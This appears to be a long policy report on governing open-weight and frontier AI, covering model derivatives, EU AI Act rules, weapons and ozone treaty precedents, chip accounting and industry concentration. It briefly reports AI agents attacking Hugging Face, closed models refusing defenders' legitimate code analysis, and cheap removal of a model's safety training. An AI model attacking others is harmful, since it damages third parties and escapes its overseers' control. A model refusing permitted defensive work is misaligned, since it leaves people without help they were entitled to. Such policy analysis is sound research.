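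Lambert and Brand found that the share of new derivative language models based on Qwen rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while the share based on Meta's Llama models fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, with about 200 new ones appearing every day. Google's models were second, with 82,506 derivatives.

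A great many modified models derive from a few important base models. A safety measure that Alibaba built into Qwen before release could carry over to many of these derivatives, at least until somebody removed it. China is the only state that can order Alibaba to add such a measure.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, by comparing when each reached the same score on Epoch's capability index. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026, up slightly from three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025.

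*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar estimate based on a different index. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched a closed OpenAI model that was 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. When the leading models are improving fast, even a short lag can mean a large difference in capability.

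Both estimates rely mostly on public tests, and developers can tune their models to do well on those. The essay *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The essay also notes that the private results might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a slightly degraded version. Four to eight months seems a reasonable range.

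Chinese developers have had the strongest open-weight models since December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich, but that nobody had used DeepSeek's famous R1 for valuable work. According to The AI Wire, most American open-weight releases with more than 100 billion parameters also start from a Chinese model.

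The lag matters because it is roughly how long a government has to respond before a dangerous capability that first appeared in a closed model reaches one that anyone can download. The EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers for about four months and has not finished a case.

### The European exemption and the one-third rule

The EU AI Act places fewer requirements on providers of open-source models than on other providers. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or an information pack for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The reasoning is that anyone can study a published model, so compulsory documents would add little, but the weights do not show what data the model was trained on.

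Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption. The licence must let everyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that the provider must not charge for it. Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't meet the first condition, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission.

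The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. This is sensible, because the provider of such a model has to assess what harm it could do, reduce the risk and report serious incidents, and publishing the weights is no substitute for any of these. If anything, publication makes the assessment more urgent, since the provider can't correct a mistake afterwards.

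Under the European Commission's guidelines on the Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission expects this to happen "only in exceptional circumstances". The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider always counts as part of the same model.

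Suppose a developer has trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier has to exceed 10^25 FLOP to become a provider. The table uses the earlier assumptions about chip speed and rent:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Compute | Share of the threshold | Chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 6 × 10^17 FLOP | 0.000006% | Under $1 |
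| 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.0006% | About $80 |
| 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6% | About $83,000 |
| 16.7 trillion tokens | 10^25 FLOP | 100% | About $14 million |

A specialised medical or legal model might need an amount of text between those in the first two rows. The third row would be a major project for most companies, but it uses less than a hundredth of the compute that the rule requires. Only thirteen developers are known to have trained any model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a company that can afford that much compute will usually prefer to train its own model.

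*European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (WilmerHale, 2025) describes a fallback for when the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took. The modifier then becomes a provider by using more than a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, or more than a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. (*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, wrongly presents these figures as the general rule.) A third of 10^25 is about the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, so the fallback would catch hardly any more modifiers of large models. A third of 10^23 costs only about $46,000. Oddly, a company is therefore much more likely to become a provider by modifying a small, weak model than a large, dangerous one.

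Those who do qualify mostly have to document only their own changes. But if the original model poses systemic risk, they take on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The rule measures how much compute a modifier used, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported that they had undone the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters for less than $200. Modifications like this fall far below the threshold. But a much lower threshold would have covered huge numbers of harmless projects. If every Qwen derivative had a provider with duties, the AI Office's 145 staff would each have over a thousand models to oversee. Companies that build a modified model into a product can still have duties as providers of an AI system, however much compute they used,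 but someone who only uploads the weights usually has none.

### What regulators can still do

Checks before release are the strongest option, because release can't be undone and the checks would apply to only about two dozen developers. They have to allow for what other people will do to the model. Testing whether it refuses to help with a biological weapon is no use if anyone can train the refusals away for $200. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it therefore fine-tuned the larger one to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and tested that version. It concluded that even this version did not reach the level it classes as high risk in its own safety rules.

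A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after hostile fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens, though it could use such information if someone put it in the prompt. The model had only 6.9 billion parameters, and it is unclear how well the method works for much larger models.

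Checks before release are weak when the regulator has little power over the developer. More than half of the developers on Lambert and Brand's list are in China, which registers AI services offered to its own public and mainly tests the content they produce. The EU can demand a risk assessment from a Chinese developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the last section suggests that a developer with no business in Europe may not reply.

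Repositories are an obvious place to regulate, since one company, Hugging Face, hosts most of the models. European law already requires hosting services to deal with illegal content once someone reports it. Hugging Face would find it much harder to examine every model in advance, because it gained about 530,000 in roughly the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day. It could concentrate on large models and on those whose uploaders openly advertise that they have removed safeguards. If it became too strict, some uploaders would move to ModelScope or to file-sharing networks with no central operator.

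Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main repository for open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. It promised that the platform would stay open to everyone and, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026), that developers would not have to use Nvidia hardware. Competition authorities in several jurisdictions have to approve the purchase (The Next Web, 2026), and Nvidia's $40 billion attempt to buy the chip designer Arm failed in 2022 because competition regulators objected.

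The sale would put Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, in charge of the repository where most people get open models. Both companies are American, so the sale wouldn't change which state has most power over the site. Nvidia earns more when more people run models on their own hardware, so it has more reason to keep the site open than to police it. But it also depends on export licences from the American government, and would find it hard to refuse if the government asked it to take down a Chinese model.

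Cloud companies can help control the largest models, since few people own the 18 H100s needed to run one. A government could order these companies not to serve a particular model, and they could identify the original files by comparing them with a known copy. Fine-tuning changes the files, so the companies would need a subtler test to detect fine-tuned versions. They would also have to inspect what their customers run more closely than they would to detect enormous training runs.

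Liability works best against people who have something to lose. A new EU directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes companies liable for harm caused by defective software, including AI. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the whole product. A German patient could therefore sue the firm in Nairobi over a wrong medical answer, but not a hobbyist who had given the same modified model away. Criminal law covers anyone who uses a model for fraud or more serious crimes, but the police have to be able to find them.

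The remaining defences do not depend on controlling the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Software makers can use capable closed models to find and repair weaknesses during the four to eight months before open-weight models catch up. These measures also work against people who use stolen weights or no AI. They help less when the output itself is the harm, as with fake sexual images of a real person. They also have to be in place everywhere, because an attacker can look for the one laboratory or hospital that lacks them.

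### The arguments for and against publishing weights

If the only reliable way to control an open-weight model is to stop its release, the benefits the world would lose by stopping it matter a great deal.

One loss would be outside scrutiny, because researchers can examine a published model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments, but can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows. This argument is weaker for open weights than for full open source. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to about 39 per cent in 2025. The Open Source Initiative argues that without the data or the code, the original developer's decisions become defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

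Open models also helped Hugging Face investigate the most serious AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the code the agents had used, the leading closed models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used a quantised copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to The AI Wire.

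Open-weight models also benefit customers by increasing competition. A customer unhappy with OpenAI's prices can rent GLM 5.3 from any of several hosting companies, or run it in-house. Without open-weight models, almost every application would depend on a few closed developers.

The benefit is greatest for states that have no frontier developer. A ministry in Nairobi or Bern can adapt an open-weight model to its own languages and laws, and keep its citizens' data in the country. In June, Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to a model overnight because of a foreign order. That can't happen to a state that has a model's weights and the hardware to run them. Hugging Face cites Switzerland and South Korea among the governments that support open models partly for this reason. States without a frontier developer still depend on others for newer models, and a developer that has published its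 weights so far can stop at any time.

Some harm from open release is well documented. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were using openly available image generators, fine-tuned for the purpose, to make sexual images of children. A company that runs a closed service can block such requests and report the user, but nobody can do this when the program runs on the offender's own computer.

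The evidence on catastrophic harm is thinner. Defenders of openness ask about marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open ones. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring instead. That conclusion was fair at the time, but the best open-weight models of 2024 were much weaker than GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3.

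Marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available, is the right thing to assess, but the measure is easy to misuse. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by arguing that a version modified to be harmful was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. The next developer can make the same argument by comparing its model with gpt-oss, and the one after that can use the next model as its baseline. Even if each step is small, twenty of them could add up to a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start. A regulator that judges releases by marginal risk should also set a fixed limit on capability.

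A developer that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it six months later, but it can't take back a model it has published. This favours delaying the release of the most capable models, but the delay keeps them from everyone who would have used them, and it can't last forever because older capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. Developers might also learn less from the delay than they would hope, because the millions of people who may have used a closed model without disaster by the time an open-weight model matches it will have used it with its safeguards on.

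## What earlier treaties did about private industry

Private companies make industrial chemicals, reactor fuel, vaccines and refrigerants, and states have written treaties that affect all of these industries. The argument from numbers contrasts AI with technologies that governments hold, which leaves these industries out. Four of the treaties allow a fairly direct test of the claim that treaties work for states but not for firms.

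Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, all but five parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civil nuclear industry, a system known as safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

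| Treaty | States parties | Civil sites or producers covered | Who inspects | International inspections a year | What is tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards (NPT) | 191, counting North Korea | Over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations | IAEA | About 3,000 field visits of all kinds | Uranium and plutonium |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | About 5,000 plants | OPCW | 200 in industry (2025) | Listed chemicals, and large-scale production of other organic chemicals |
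| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 | None | Nobody | None | Nothing |
| Montreal Protocol | 197, plus the EU | A few dozen CFC producers at the start | National authorities only | None | Production of and trade in listed substances |

All four treaties reach companies only through national law. In 2004 the UN Security Council extended the duty to pass such laws to states outside the treaties. Its Resolution 1540 requires every state to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands. Investigators had just exposed the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which had bought centrifuge parts from private workshops in several countries and supplied Libya, among others.

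Not every state has passed the laws needed to carry out the chemical weapons convention. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reviews the 24 states involved in talks on a Middle East free of chemical weapons. Fourteen have comprehensive laws, five have partial ones and five have none. Two of the five with none are outside the treaty. The other three have joined it but have no laws applying it to companies.

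### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches factories

The chemical convention is the closest precedent for a treaty on AI companies, because it covers thousands of commercial plants that mostly make harmless products. It works in four steps:

1. The state passes a law. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain chemicals to supply information and admit inspectors. In India, refusing or delaying an inspection is an offence, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.
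2. Firms declare what they make. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, which a state may hold only in tiny amounts. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals are ordinary industrial products that could also go into a weapon. A plant must declare these above set quantities, such as 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3. It must also declare if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because its equipment might be able to make a weapon.
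3. The state passes the declarations on to the OPCW. For 2024, 90 states had something to declare, and 21 of them did so late, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).
4. International inspectors visit a sample of the plants to check the declarations. In 2025 they made 200 visits in 39 states, as reported in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Eleven were to Schedule 1 facilities, 49 to Schedule 2 plants, 10 to Schedule 3 plants and 130 to plants that make other organic chemicals.

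The national office that does this work can be small relative to the industry. Britain's office deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Most report only small quantities, which the office adds up into national totals. In 2025 one organisation made a full declaration for Schedule 1 chemicals, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for other organic chemicals. The OPCW visited British industry three times that year.

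The inspectors choose Schedule 1 and 2 sites according to risk and return to them fairly often. For the rest, a computer draws plants at random, weighted by geography and by what is known about each plant. The treaty limits the number of these random visits a state must accept each year to three plus 5 per cent of its declared plants, up to 20. A state with 20 plants can receive four visits, one for every five plants, while a state with 1,000 can receive 20, one for every fifty. Assuming each declaring organisation had one plant, Britain's limit in 2024 was six, and it received six visits. The rule spreads the burden among states, but it makes plants in the largest chemical industries the least likely to be inspected.

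Across all categories, 200 visits a year to about 5,000 plants mean that each plant is visited on average once every 25 years. The OPCW plans 210 visits for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though its director-general warned in March that rising costs and poor security might prevent it from completing even the 210.

### What the chemical inspectors miss

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only sites that a state has declared. For undeclared sites, the treaty provides "challenge inspections", which no state has ever requested. Any party can demand one at short notice anywhere in another party's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it.

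Syria shows how much a government can hide. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, but it kept part of its programme secret and went on using chemical weapons. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors got much better access. The OPCW reported in March 2026 that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, and that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declarations were still unresolved.

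The lists also lag behind chemistry. The nerve agent used to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was on none of the schedules, according to CBW Events, and the parties added its chemical family only afterwards. In November 2025 the OPCW's director-general warned in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) that science now allows toxic chemicals to be produced outside any verification. AI may make this worse. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe a small North Carolina drug company that used AI to look for toxic molecules. Within hours it had 40,000 candidates, many of them predicted to be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

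The ban covers more than the chemicals on the lists, because any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone uses it to poison people. An AI treaty could likewise ban certain uses broadly and closely monitor a short list of things that are easy to measure.

The worst known violator of the chemical convention was a government, contrary to the argument from numbers. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states, and companies had generally let the inspectors in. But hardly any chemical company wants to make nerve agents, so obeying the treaty takes little more than paperwork. A frontier AI developer would have much more reason to resist, because an AI treaty would restrict the product it earns its revenue from.

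### A biological convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has a support office with a handful of staff, but no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, then ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the following two decades.

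From 1995 to 2001, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol for verifying compliance. The final draft, about 200 pages long, would have required states to declare sites such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. International staff would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated accusations of violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that the measures would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk. The talks collapsed because they required consensus.

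The American drug makers' association had opposed routine visits because it feared that inspectors would learn trade secrets, such as how its members grow their production strains. Chemical manufacturers, by contrast, had helped negotiators design the chemical convention's inspections a few years earlier, opened plants for trial runs and lobbied the US Senate to ratify the treaty. One reason was that the convention restricts trade with states that don't join, which would have cost American exporters a lot of money. The biological protocol gave drug companies no comparable incentive. Their opposition was probably not decisive, since the US government had its own objections.

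Biology is also harder to inspect. A fermenter used to make vaccine can be growing anthrax a few days later, and a vial of bacteria can become a large stock just as quickly, so inspectors learn little from measuring quantities. In 2022 the parties set up a working group that could again discuss compliance and verification. The president of the conference said that no issue would be excluded, according to the journal of IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute, but the journal described rapid progress as unlikely.

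### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with producers and users

In the 1980s five American companies made CFCs, while about 5,000 used them, by the industry's own estimate. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol left the users alone and limited each country's consumption, which they defined as

production + imports − exports

A government could calculate this from the records of a few factories and its customs service. The American environmental agency gave each producer and importer an allowance and reduced it over time. CFCs became scarce and expensive, and users switched to substitutes without inspectors visiting them. Since a 1997 amendment, parties must also license imports and exports. The United States added a simpler licence for the many small repair businesses, under which only certified technicians may buy most refrigerants.

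The small number of producers made the Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs possible, but the producers also had two reasons to accept it. DuPont, the largest, with about a quarter of the world market, expected to sell the substitutes and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, so a company could not avoid the rules just by moving to one of them. Richer states later paid factories in poorer ones to close.

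The most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol involved private companies. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although production should have ended in 2010. Other researchers traced at least about half of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had evidently found an illegal supply. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell quickly. The treaty had no inspectors, but the breach could still be stopped because the gas was measurable in the air and China was willing to act.

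### Counting chips and counting weights

An AI treaty could track chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. At each nuclear site, the operator keeps accounts and the inspectors look for a gap:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. It schedules inspections to detect a loss of that size before anyone could turn the material into a weapon, which for some materials means inspecting about once a month.

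The same equation applies to chips with serial numbers. Suppose a country has registered a million of them and secretly moved 3,200, enough to train a model with 10^25 FLOP in three months. Auditors who ask to see 935 chips chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But they could not detect chips that nobody registered.

The number of sites also looks manageable. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for at most 6,250 data centres with 3,200 each. That is similar to the number of chemical plants, and the true number must be far lower because hyperscalers keep their chips in much larger groups.

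Inspectors would find it harder to detect a data centre that has all its chips but is using them to train a forbidden model. If they visited 4 per cent of sites a year, as the chemical inspectors do, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of visiting during a given three-month training run. An AI agency would therefore need some form of continuous monitoring, or inspectors stationed at the largest sites. It would also have to revise its quantities constantly, because the number of chips needed for a given capability falls every year, whereas 25 kilograms of uranium-235 will be as significant in 2050 as it is now.

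This kind of accounting can't detect the copying of trained weights, because the original stays in place and the equation still balances. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) points out that inspectors can find tiny amounts of nuclear material in routine checks. Weights also lack this kind of physical trace. In this respect they are more like bacteria than uranium, and the Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent.

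| What helped earlier treaties | Chips and data centres | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, especially for advanced chips | Few developers, but anyone with a copy can make more |
| A traceable material | Yes, if chips are registered when made | No |
| Large facilities | Yes, for frontier training | No, the files fit on a few disks |
| Substitutes | Older chips, for less demanding work | Weaker models, for many ordinary uses |
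| States willing to police their own companies | Partly, through export controls | Before release only |

Substitutes matter to governments as well as to companies. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Armies that gave up nerve gas still had bombs and missiles. A government that expects advanced AI to decide future wars might not accept an older model instead, even if most hospitals and banks would.

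A treaty can also require states to police their companies. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States would be responsible for damage that an American developer's AI agents did abroad. That would give the US government a reason to supervise the developer before any damage occurred, though somebody would still have to make a powerful state pay.

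### An IAEA and a non-proliferation treaty for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, raised the idea of an agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. The fullest version so far, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), starts from national regulation of large training runs.

Its International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether developers follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. The last task is modelled on the nuclear system, in which states that accept inspections get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The agency would grow in five phases. Government institutes would first test the newest models, then share methods through an international network, and then agree on common standards at summits. Monitoring and trial inspections of data centres would come last.

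A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would put pressure on states by allowing only those whose rules the agency had certified to import the most advanced chips. It too would develop in phases, starting with a register that gives each chip an identity, then adding random audits, and later security features built into the chips. One proposed method of remote monitoring is to send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an unreported training run.

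The paper argues that AI suppliers are easier to control than nuclear suppliers. Each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The paper also acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better training methods, or training spread over many small sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

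A rival proposal, for an International AI Organisation, would certify governments instead of companies and data centres. The UN's civil aviation agency similarly checks whether each state supervises its airlines properly and leaves the airlines to the state. Such a body would have at most about 200 governments to examine, and the thirteen developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP are based in only four countries. But the organisation would have to trust national inspectors more than the IAEA does.

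Like the Secure Chips Agreement, the American chip rules of November 2026 make access to chips conditional. But the United States has not offered other countries access in exchange for following a set of safety rules, and it accepts no outside inspection of its own developers.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Critics say that AI is too widely spread for this kind of treaty. Klyman and Piliero note that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two, and that development spans tens of firms and countries. But tens of firms is not many for a treaty, since the OPCW deals with thousands of chemical plants. The critics' stronger point is that models one generation behind the best are free to download, a problem the nuclear-style proposals do little to address.

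A related objection is that AI lacks an ingredient that suppliers can withhold. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear system an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Smugglers have taken many advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. The essay accepts that export controls cause delay, which may be very valuable if governments use it to prepare. Buyers evaded the nuclear cartel too, as Khan's customers show. Chinese progress in chip making would ruin a cartel that excludes China but do much less harm to an agreement that China had joined.

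AI also has far broader uses than nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and AI Frontiers argues that AI is not a weapon at all. Chemistry is just as general as AI, and states have banned one use of it and inspect the plants that matter most. But that precedent only partly applies to AI, because a chemical inspector can usually see whether a plant makes a listed substance, while an AI system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, as Klyman and Piliero observe. An agency could count the chips used for such a model fairly well, but it could not certify the model as peaceful in the way that the IAEA can certify a reactor.

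Afina and Lewis object that governments built the nuclear system because they feared a proven danger, whereas in 2023 there was no hard evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. There is more evidence of serious danger now, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but nothing comparable to Hiroshima. But states do not always wait for proof. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, though it helped that the substitutes were fairly cheap.

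The critics also prefer other models, such as the American drug regulator, international standards bodies and the civil aviation agency. The proposed International AI Organisation is itself modelled on the civil aviation agency, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want common standards for developers, and they disagree mainly about whether to withhold chips from states that refuse to adopt the standards.

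The objection from great-power politics is harder to answer. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that the IAEA's intrusive inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that the great powers have not submitted to anything similar. The nine developers with the most capable models are all in the United States and China. The NPT allows both countries to keep nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards only on civil sites they choose to offer. The chemical convention is more encouraging, because OPCW inspectors visit plants in both countries and watched the United States destroy the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. But the United States had already decided it could do without chemical weapons before it let the inspectors in.

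## Whether a more concentrated industry would be easier to govern

The Montreal Protocol worked partly because few companies made CFCs. The same reasoning suggests that AI would be easier to govern if fewer companies developed it, and that a government worried about catastrophe should welcome a shrinking number of frontier developers. Inspectors could visit each firm more often, and fewer firms would be able to cause a disaster.

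A small group should also find it easier to agree. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better at paying for things that benefit all their members. A member will pay the whole cost if its own share of the benefit is larger. Suppose a better way to contain escaped AI agents would cost $1 billion to develop and save the industry $10 billion, spread equally. With five firms, each saves $2 billion, so any of them would gain by paying for it alone. With twelve, each saves about $830 million, and nobody pays unless firms share the cost. With 5,862, each saves $1.7 million and would rather wait for someone else to act.

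But Olson's theory is about benefits to the group's own members. Most victims of an epidemic would have no connection to the AI industry, so five developers might easily agree to do too little to prevent one. They might also agree to keep prices high.

### Racing against fewer rivals

Fewer rivals may also mean less pressure to skip safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

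A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins. When *µ* is high, skill mostly decides the race, because teams differ a lot in skill and can gain relatively little by dropping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and would now win with a slightly more dangerous AI, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*). No team can then do better by changing its safety level alone, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is

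1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

or zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, *e* = 1: two teams | Five teams | *µ* = 4, *e* = 0.5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
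| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more risk. In the exception, risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. This happens because teams that know only their own skill cut corners only when they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. The race is more dangerous when teams have information about skill than when they have none. When everyone's skill is public, a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

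According to the formula, the race can also become safer while the number of teams stays the same. Because *n* appears only multiplied by *e*, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk exactly as much as halving their number would. If *µ* and *e* both start at 1, either change lowers the risk from 80 to 60 per cent. Raising *µ* from 1 to 4 instead would lower it to 20 per cent, though governments can do little about how much skill matters.

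In the model, the race ends when one team wins, and only that team can cause a disaster, whereas real developers overtake each other every few months and any of them can release something dangerous. The model also has no regulator, and it assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Perhaps most importantly for a debate about concentration, a team that wins safely gets the full value of 1 however it then uses its power. In the model, a single team would have nobody to race and would take every precaution, so the assumptions themselves favour a monopoly.

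Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks precautions can help a company compete, which he calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. This is his own account, but it is plausible for practices that job applicants can see. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to lead by example, and that this makes others race too.

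### Capture and dependence

Small groups are also good at lobbying, for the reason Olson gave. Five companies that each stand to gain billions from a rule will pay for lobbyists, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars won't. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit (known as regulatory capture), for example by making it hard for new competitors to enter.

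Anthropic has faced this charge since at least June 2026, when Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar accusation. Companies can benefit from a good rule, so the accusation is not enough to decide whether governments should require the tests, but it is a good reason not to let Anthropic write them.

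A state may also come to depend on a company too much to punish it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that funds tracking some global share indexes then had to buy its stock. A severe penalty would now hurt ordinary savers as well as the company. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) that governments also become reluctant to restrain AI companies when they see them as assets in the competition with China. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows that this reluctance has limits, although the suspension was fairly short and came before the company went public.

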